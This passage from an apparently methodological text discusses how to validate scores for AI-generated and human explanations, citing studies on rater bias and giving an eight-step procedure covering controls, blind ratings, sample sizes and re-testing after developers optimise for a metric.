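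*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared human ratings of the reasons people give for their forecasts with the accuracy of those forecasts. Text features that went with higher ratings, among features such as the use of facts or extreme confidence, also tended to go with more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.45. But across individual forecasts, the correlation between average rating and accuracy was only 0.07. Raters gave too much credit for length and factual presentation, and they largely ignored extreme confidence, which was a strong sign of a bad forecast.

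A public ranking needs a metric that orders systems correctly, whereas a program that filters explanations before showing them to users needs one that scores individual explanations accurately. Validating a metric at the system level requires many systems, because each system counts as one data point however many explanations it contributes. With ten systems, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89.

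### A procedure for validating a score

A benchmark builder could avoid most of these failures by working through the following steps:

1. **Write down the claim, then choose the question that tests it.** A claim that explanations help people decide needs a decision task, because people may prefer the less useful of two aids. If the claim is about faithfulness, test the model with interventions or constructed cases. Levy and colleagues' participants could not trace a model's reasoning by reading it.
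2. **Recruit the intended users and give them what they would normally have.** A model reader is a substitute that needs its own validation. In Warren and colleagues' study, access to the source documents may have changed what the explanations could add.
3. **Include bad explanations, wrong answers and unusual inputs.** Lukassen and colleagues found clear harm only on corrupted data. Run a pilot as well, to check that participants can beat a constant guess, which the model readers in that study failed to do when judging errors.
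4. **Add controls.** Some participants should see the model's answer alone, and others an explanation of a different case. Without the placebo, a rise in confidence could look like a response to the content.
5. **Collect independent ratings, with reasons, before any discussion.** Hide the metric's score from the raters. The builders of T-FIX showed annotators the labels that their pipeline had already assigned, which may have influenced the annotators' verdicts. Keep every rating, so that others can separate mistakes from differences of view.
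6. **Set the number of explanations from the interval you need.** To know an agreement rate of 80% to within five points takes about 250 explanations. Spend money on more explanations before adding raters, and count systems separately. The test of evidence from human rights cases used only ten cases and one assessor for its final verdicts, so its exact counts are uncertain.
7. **Report agreement both across systems and within each one.** Put it beside the result of a trivial method, such as approving everything, and beside the agreement of one expert with the others. A pooled correlation can hide a metric that ranks every system's explanations backwards.
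8. **Repeat the study after developers start competing on the score.** Schuff and colleagues found that the HotpotQA scores became less informative about human ratings the longer they were in use. Draw the new sample from current systems, since the old explanations can't show how developers have learned to raise the score.
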